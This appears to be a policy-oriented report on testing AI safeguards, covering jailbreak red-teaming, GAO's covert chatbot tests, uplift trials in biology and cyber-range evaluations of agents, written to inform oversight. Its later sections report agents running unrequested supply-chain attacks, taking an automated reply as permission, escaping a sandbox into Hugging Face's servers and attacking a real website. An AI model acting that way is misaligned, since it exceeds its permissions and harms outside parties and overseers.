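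Test results may also depend on the type of account. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, told GAO that it moderates accounts differently, and that the paid US accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. If that is right, GAO's result for Grok may not hold for other customers. Covert testers can use several types of account and report the results for each separately.

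### Instructions and the time limit

Ahmad and colleagues match testers' instructions to the purpose of the test. Testers looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, while testers working from a defined threat model get set topics and a set format for their findings. They also need to know what the model can do, which safeguards it has and how to record results. The interface also matters, because API access suits automated attacks, the ordinary product shows what users would experience, and a specialised platform can display several answers to the same request side by side.

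The organisers should set the time limit before anyone starts. A team that finds nothing in 40 hours has shown only that the safeguard held against that team for that long.

UK AISI measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to comply with a range of harmful requests. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart. The attacks worked about equally well on both, but the later system took about 40 times as much expert effort. The British government's announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a rise from minutes to several hours. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

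Time is a sensible measure for this kind of attack because the main protection is the effort of finding a universal jailbreak. Someone who has one can reuse it for many requests with little extra effort. But the 40-fold rise comes from comparing just two systems and concerns biological misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost anything else. UK AISI says progress has not been universal. The government's announcement makes the rise sound more general than it was by describing it as an increase "between model generations".

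Differences within one model can be nearly as large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's red-teaming, the speaker said that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The ministry therefore can't infer from a good result in biology how well a model's safeguards would block requests for help attacking hospital computers.

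OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date" (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query in the test, including those in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. This is close to the earlier figure of five hours for biology, but the two figures can't show whether safeguards are improving because they cover different subjects and models.

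Expert hours also don't measure how long a criminal would need. UK AISI's team has had a lot of practice, and the ministry's imagined groups would probably be slower, but they would need almost no time if someone gave them a working method. Expert hours can also fall because testers have built better automated tools, even if the safeguards are as strong as before. A useful report would state the team's experience, its tools and the computing time along with the hours.

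### Scoring the answers and checking them

OpenAI asks its testers to record each request and answer, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for that rating. Staff then decide whether the answer broke a company policy, and sometimes no policy covers it. For example, the speech version of GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice during testing without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI used these findings to build safeguards and tests that detect departures from the approved voice. An outside tester shouldn't depend on the company's policies to score answers, and needs to define what counts as a harmful answer before the attacks begin.

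A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. UK AISI cautions that its compliance scores don't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. It helps to score compliance and accuracy separately, then check whether the people in the threat model could follow the answer. For the ministry, a correct answer that only a security professional would understand matters less than one that the amateur programmers in its threat model could act on.

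Someone other than the attacker should check the answers, preferably without knowing which model gave them. This is especially important if a program did the first scoring. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 10,000 automated requests, and the grading program catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless answers. It will flag about 110 answers, of which fewer than a tenth are harmful. An official who saw only that total would think the safeguards failed about 11 times as often as they did.

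### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

GAO's publicly reported test followed most of these steps. MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO used survey and web-traffic data to select four widely used US platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It wrote two attack scenarios, one aimed at mass casualties and one at economic damage, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. Investigators then posed as ordinary users and tried to get help planning the attacks.

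All four platforms applied some safeguards, such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. GAO got around them with common techniques, and every platform produced usable information in less than 12 hours. GAO has not published the techniques or said which platform gave which answers.

The investigators assembled plans from the answers, adding material from outside sources and their own experience. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but for safety they modified some checks and left some instructions untested. They found mistakes, including inaccurate maps, but still judged the plans largely viable. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO as acknowledging that the details "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet. GAO was concerned that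 the platforms had produced in hours what could otherwise have taken weeks or months, although it had no comparison group to measure the time saved.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the test captured one point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between platforms. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with all of this. The investigators assigned scenarios at random, which prevented them from giving a platform the scenario they expected it to fail. But they tested each platform only once, on one scenario, so any difference between two platforms could come from the scenario or from luck. Google and the other companies pointed out that their models had changed since the test.

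OpenAI objected to the scoring, saying that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO replied that its methodology gave more information on this and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. The reply establishes that the safeguards failed, but not how good the plans would have been without the investigators' additions. A less experienced attacker might not have been able to turn the same answers into a viable plan. A future test could settle this by having experts grade the raw answers before they see the assembled plan.

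Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directed the work at GAO, described discussing more than 300 prompts with one company. Its representatives said that a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they were after. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and identified three (about 0.9 per cent) that fell short of its policies. ChatGPT did well by that count, but an attacker may need only a few good answers, and answers that individually break no policy may be useful together.

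GAO showed that investigators using common techniques could bypass the safeguards of four leading chatbots within a day. One success on each platform was enough to show this, but estimating how often such attempts succeed would have required many more tests.

### What the counts can show

If GAO's four successful attempts were a random sample of attempts against chatbots in general, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would start at about 40 per cent. At that rate, all four attempts would succeed with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, and at lower rates the result would be even less likely. So even under this favourable assumption, four successes out of four are compatible with safeguards that block more than half of attempts.

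But the assumption isn't met. GAO chose the four platforms because many people use them, and randomized only which scenario each one received. The 40 per cent figure therefore can't be reliably generalized to other chatbots, and a test of the same four next year might give a different result.

When every attempt fails, testers can still calculate an upper limit on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3 divided by *n*, which is about 1 per cent after 300 failures.

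If each try has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting past a model's safeguards, an attacker who makes 200 independent tries has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A tester who makes 300 such tries has a 22 per cent chance of seeing no success. The ministry could easily receive a clean report on a model whose safeguards most persistent attackers would get past.

This is why account suspensions matter. If the company reliably closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker with one account has less than a 10 per cent chance of success at the same rate per try. If the attacker can open ten accounts, the chance goes back to 63 per cent. A test that leaves out the company's monitoring can't distinguish these situations.

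These calculations all assume that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 300 failures consist of 10 ideas, each worded in 30 ways, and that all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have then made only 10 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. Testers should report how many different approaches they used as well as how many requests they sent.

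Large-scale testing also shows that safeguards that stop most single attempts can still fail against a sustained campaign. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Only about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded, but every model was vulnerable. The success rate probably varies widely between models and types of request, so the ministry shouldn't apply the average to any particular product.

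### Telling the developer and testing again

Once testers have a working jailbreak, they have to decide who should know about it. The developer needs the exact requests to fix the weakness, but a criminal could use them too. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict control over who can see such material, and responsible disclosure. In practice, the public can learn that the attack worked, its general type and how long it took, while the developer receives the full details. Other developers may also need those details, since several models can share a weakness.

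UK AISI gives its results to the companies, which try to fix any problems and report back. GAO's arrangement seems to have worked less well for at least one company. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings. In October it asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026). The tests had taken place in the spring, but covert testing doesn't require such a delay, because the testers can tell the company everything as soon as they finish.

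Publishing anything carries some risk. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Walsh said that GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release its work. He thought that keeping quiet would have meant ignoring the danger. GAO compromised by publishing the result without the prompts. This seems reasonable, although it means that outsiders have to take much of the scoring on trust.

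The simplest retest after the repair is to send the old requests again. OpenAI says it did this with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra refused the three prompts that had previously drawn inadequate responses. IBTimes UK notes that nobody independent has verified this. A model can also answer the same request differently each time, so if OpenAI sent each prompt only once, the refusals are compatible with those prompts succeeding more than half the time.

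Old requests are still worth keeping because a developer can easily reuse them on every new version. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many prompts similar to those its testers had written. It then checked automatically that the system refused the forbidden requests or rewrote them to be acceptable. This protects against the return of a known weakness. To find out whether the repair also stops new attacks, the developer needs new attackers with the same time limit as the first team. They should also include some legitimate requests, to check that the model doesn't refuse to help people such as a hospital's own security staff.

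The rush before a release can easily leave no time to retest safeguards after they are changed. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The published six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed, and there is no corresponding figure for the final version.

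### The charge of security theatre

In a 2024 paper cited by Ahmad and colleagues, Feffer and colleagues ask in their title whether red-teaming for generative AI is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theatre means precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. The suspicion is understandable, because a developer can choose the attackers, the model version and the questions, decide what to publish, and then announce that experts have tested its product. UK AISI has also found a way past the safeguards of every system it has examined. If testers always succeed and companies keep releasing models, it is fair to ask what the tests are for.

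Defenders of red-teaming can point to changes that particular tests led to. Testers of an early DALL-E system found a class of requests that got around its ban on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before releasing it. The difference between ten minutes and five hours in UK AISI's work also suggests that safeguards improve where companies invest in them, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from red-teaming. Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI and UK AISI, which both have an interest in the method's reputation. Ahmad and colleagues say that red-teaming is not a panacea, and that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and a way to hold developers accountable for the findings.

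The charge seems right about tests whose results could not have changed anything, and about announcements that leave out how the testers worked. It is much weaker against a test that led to a repair and a retest. The ministry can check for the first problem before testing begins by asking the company to state in writing which results would delay the release.

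## Measuring how much a model helps someone do harm

A harmful answer does not by itself show uplift, and GAO acknowledged that the details its investigators obtained were not novel. To measure how much a model helps, researchers need a control group of similar people who work without it.

Researchers define "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a RAND paper that counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, and contrasts this with UK AISI's focus on how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks in the real world. The ministry cares about real-world harm, but trials have to use safe tasks, so someone always has to argue from performance on those tasks to what bad actors could do.

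The result can also look large or small depending on how researchers express it. If the model raises the share of groups that succeed from 1 to 2 per cent, the success rate has doubled, but 98 per cent still fail. If it raises the share from 40 to 60 per cent, the rate is only 1.5 times as high, but 20 more groups in every hundred succeed. A report should give the success rates both with and without the model.

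### Design choices

The usual design is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the model. The largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory took place in summer 2025, and is the one whose result Parry and colleagues' forecasters overestimated. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe how they ran it (an LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots). Their choices show what anyone planning a trial has to settle:

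| Design choice | What Hong and colleagues did | How a poor choice misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control group | Gave it the internet but blocked AI tools | AI help that leaks into this group hides uplift |
| Participants' skill | Recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience | Results for one level of skill may not hold for another |
| Proxy task | Set separate laboratory tasks with safe materials | An easier task can overstate what people could do in reality |
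| Time allowed | Gave 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | If nobody has time to finish, the groups look alike |
| Model version | Provided leading models without safety filters | Refusals can hide what a model knows |
| Blinded scoring | Mixed both groups' samples before grading | Graders may favour the group they expect to do better |
| Outcome fixed in advance | Registered completion of three core tasks | Researchers can pick whichever result looks best |

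It is becoming harder to keep a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI, and that participants can use commercial models at home or swap tips. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in search results and put the two groups in separate rooms. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

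Paid volunteers may also be less motivated than a determined attacker and give up sooner. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives may dramatically affect performance. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. This helps, but it is hard to know how closely the participants' persistence matches that of someone who wants to cause an epidemic.

The ministry would leave the safeguards on to learn what criminals gain from the product as sold, and turn them off to learn what criminals could gain if someone found a universal jailbreak.

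Researchers should fix the main outcome in advance because each extra outcome they test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a model has no effect and researchers test five independent outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, they have about a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding at least one "significant" result. Plans can still change for good reasons. Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required in one task to a fifth of the original because they could give participants only small volumes of material. They made the change after the study, but before they knew who had been in which group.

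### RAND's test of attack planning

An earlier study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), tested plans instead of laboratory work. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, with three teams assigned to each of four invented scenarios. One of the three teams had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

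Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and then scored again. The researchers combined the scores for biological and operational feasibility using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The geometric mean makes sense for an attack that fails if either the biology or the operation fails.

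The plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those written without one, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). No plan scored in the scale's satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what models could help with at the time.

That conclusion was too strong for a study of twelve teams. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the study could not exclude a modest benefit. The teams' skills also seem to have mattered more than the models did. Mouton and colleagues gave a model to three additional teams with different backgrounds. Two knew little about biology or language models and produced the worst and third-worst of the fifteen plans. The third was expert in jailbreaks and produced the best plan, though mainly by reading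 academic papers carefully. Only four experts scored that plan, and they did so without the discussion round that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

Refusals also affected the result. Teams using one of the models said it declined so many detailed questions that they went back to Google. For those teams, the study measured the model and its safeguards together, and can't show what they would have done with a working jailbreak.

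The 2023 models that Mouton and colleagues tested are now several generations old. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Mouton and colleagues had also warned that they had not measured how far the 2023 models were from being useful. An official who cites their result as evidence about current models is misusing it.

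### A trial in a real laboratory

By 2025 models were doing well on biology questions, but nobody knew whether a beginner could turn their answers into laboratory work. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. All received four hours of training in using language models, then worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used materials that could not be combined into anything dangerous.

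The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

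There were some signs that the models helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the count as 16 out of 17. Both counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because someone who gets further in a task usually adds to the totals for several steps at once.

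After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole three-task sequence, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so compounding the single-task estimate to conclude that models nearly triple the chance of completing the sequence would be wrong. These figures deserve less weight than the registered outcome because the researchers chose the analysis after the fact, but they are based on much more of the data.

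Records of participants' behaviour help explain the weak effect. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did no better on the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA task, participants with models submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right things, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

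### What the trial could detect

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For two equal groups of *n* people, with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the difference that a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is approximately

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With 76 people in each group and a control rate of 6.6 per cent, the two sides are equal when *p*₂ is about 22 per cent. So the trial could reliably detect only a rise to more than three times the control rate. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement. Under the same approximation, this lowers *p*₂ to about 20 per cent.

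Their own calculation leads to the same conclusion. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had a 36 per cent chance of detecting the increase. A trial like this one would more often than not miss the doubling at which the ministry planned to restrict the model.

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected from pilot work that 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the other group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from the control group's 6.6 per cent, they would have needed about 320 people in each group. If the control group's rate had been 30 per cent, about 40 in each group would have been enough to detect a doubling.

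The ministry could therefore save a lot of money by choosing a main outcome that a fair share of the control group can reach, such as completing an intermediate step. But a model that helps more people complete an intermediate step may not help any more of them complete the whole task.

### Question sets and other substitutes

Few organisations can run an eight-week laboratory study with 153 people for every new model. A set of questions costs far less, and a developer can put the same ones to each model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions released in October 2026. The company Scale AI developed it with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which had recently been renamed CAISSI. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover knowledge that people could use for good or harm.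 Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly.

DualChem does test whether models refuse potentially dangerous questions, which an uplift trial with the safeguards off would miss. Models usually answered a question even when they flagged it as potentially dangerous, and Scale found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them.

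Scale's research lead said the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model. The published scores can't measure that, because they come from testing models, not novices. A novice has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the work. Without a control group, the scores also can't show how many of the questions a person could answer with a search engine.

Other recent tests have the same gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent on an older public set of 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. It acknowledges that the set doesn't assess whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation. *CyberDualEval* (2026) is more relevant to the ministry's concern about hospitals. It covers 430 tasks, each with three phases from analysing a software flaw to exploiting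 it, and scores how much a model's response reduces the effort still needed for misuse. This is closer to measuring uplift than an accuracy score is, but it estimates the effort saved without observing attackers.

Question sets also become less informative as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tasks no longer reveal anything about what newer models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter more for real risks, so an average over all questions may hide the progress officials most need to see.

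An intermediate method is to have people answer questions with and without a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test with 57 novices, who worked at computers for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The groups were small, and ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed rather than random order.

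This uplift is about three times the estimate for a typical laboratory task, even though both studies used models from around mid-2025. The two ratios measure different things, and a low control score makes a large ratio easier to reach. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that success on written tasks means success in the laboratory.

A person using a model may also perform worse than the model alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22 per cent for leading experts, 28 per cent for novices with models and 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models alone. Those models are newer than the ones the novices used, which probably explains part of the gap. But Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. Uplift could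 rise as people become more practised, even if the models stay the same.

### Reassurance, or a test too small and too early

A minister could reasonably take some comfort from the laboratory trial. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, eight weeks and models without safety filters, and 73 of the 77 still failed to complete the core tasks. Real attackers would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, all of which the trial left out. If models had turned beginners into competent virologists, the trial would very probably have detected this.

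A sceptic would reply that the ministry needs to know about much smaller effects than that, and about newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding people back. They also found that the accuracy of such advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. Better models can therefore remove the barrier of wrong advice, though more text may never teach someone to handle cells. A repeat of the trial still might not find uplift, since participants would have to follow the better advice.

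Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, which beginners often can't. If so, a null result for beginners offers little reassurance about a malicious graduate student.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial run of a laboratory protocol on volunteers and recommends describing in detail how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power. It argues that regulators don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that depends on one answer. Description was useful in Hong's trial, where the chat records were more informative than the main outcome. But capability thresholds exist to trigger decisions, and a ministry deciding whether to restrict a model will need an estimate of how many more people succeed with its help.

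Developers have acted on less evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with novices found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. It can be sensible to add safeguards when a small trial finds uplift, because unnecessary safeguards mostly cause inconvenience, but a small trial that finds no uplift is a much weaker reason to remove them.

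The ministry can avoid much of this argument by deciding in advance how much uplift it would accept, and it should call a result reassuring only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit is a doubling, Hong's main result is inconclusive because the interval extends to 2.62. If the limit is a tripling, the result is reassuring about those novices and the models of mid-2025.

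Where to set the limit depends on how much uplift increases harm, and the two needn't rise in proportion. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Because an epidemic is so grave, a ministry might well find that increase unacceptable and set a lower limit. It would then need a larger trial, or an outcome that more people can reach, before it could treat a null result as reassuring.

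## Testing autonomous agents safely and validly

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and it takes a series of actions towards a goal. In an uplift trial, volunteers do the work and ask the model for advice, whereas an agent does the work itself. A chatbot might teach the groups in the ministry's threat model how to attack a hospital, but an agent might also carry out the attack.

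Testers can judge a chatbot by reading its answers, but they have to let an agent act in order to judge it. The ministry's testers would need an environment, such as a copy of a small hospital's network with invented patients. They would give the agent a task, such as taking control of the records server, and permissions, which specify the machines it may attack and whether it may use the internet. Software would keep a transcript of every action and any reasoning the model writes out. The test would run in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer system, so that nothing the agent does can reach a real hospital.

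An agent with a live connection can damage computers outside the test before anyone reads the transcript, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer has no effect until someone uses it. Mistakes in the set-up can also make the results misleading. If a test copy of a hospital's network contains an unintended shortcut, an agent that takes it will appear better at attacking hospitals than it is.

### Simulated attacks on a company network

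Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of characters. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, because the public tasks it had adapted were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

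One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions reports that a later version of Mythos completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, but the site could not check this figure against UK AISI's page.

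Ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the apparent doubling is real. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes out of 10, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 out of 10. These intervals overlap heavily, though that alone doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two versions were equally good and succeeded in nine of the twenty runs between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time. UK AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

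The share of finished runs is also very sensitive to small changes in reliability. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed each step 96.3 per cent of the time would finish 30 per cent of its runs, and one that completed each step 98.4 per cent of the time would finish 60 per cent. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker could help a model past the one step where it usually fails, so testers should report where each run stopped.

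UK AISI ended each run once the model had used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point, so a higher limit would probably have produced a better result. But the range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

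A failed run can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computer systems that came first. The failure was therefore little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the later version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

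UK AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it took five months to build and that UK AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Two models had solved it by December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The confidence interval for a success rate of 12 out of 12 starts at about 74 per cent. A dozen runs are too few to tell a 30 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one, but enough to tell a model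 that always succeeds from one that always fails.

This result also has limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, switched off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and included no security team to respond. A wrong router setting also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, so they didn't have to break into the outer machines first. The NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the ministry can't count on expense to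 stop a small group.

### Attacks that nobody requested

Range scores measure whether an agent can do what testers ask, but testers also need to know whether it will do things they have not asked for. UK AISI examined this before the release of GPT-6 Astra by looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on, in a simulation without internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on simulated targets outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

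The conditions made the behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. UK AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that normally block hacking. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the testers gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have pushed it towards less obvious routes. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

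An official therefore shouldn't read 29.2 per cent as the chance that Astra will attack someone in real use. More worryingly, Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after UK AISI reworded the instructions to limit the test explicitly to certain local systems.

The comparison with Sol also needs care, because a more capable model could complete more attacks without attempting more. Test reports should give the rates of attempts and successes separately. The ranking may also depend on the test. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's announcement presented Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI later clarified in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

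### Tests that reached real systems

UK AISI's simulation resembled earlier real incidents. In July and early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. Containment failed differently in each case.

OpenAI was testing agents in an environment isolated from the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's servers. *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Allens, says the agents were looking for information that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face's security team eventually detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI had relied on a barrier that the skill under test could defeat, since a strong cyber agent is good at finding unknown flaws. A second barrier of a different kind, or someone monitoring traffic outside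 the first, would have made the test less dependent on one piece of software.

The tests run with Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models' hacking abilities, failed for a simpler reason. OpenAI (2026) explains that Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected. The name of one fictional target matched a real domain, and a model attacked the real website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), lists Anthropic and Meta models as affected too. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Meta has confirmed that its model exploited a weakness in another company, but has not confirmed a further claim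 that the model altered that company's systems.

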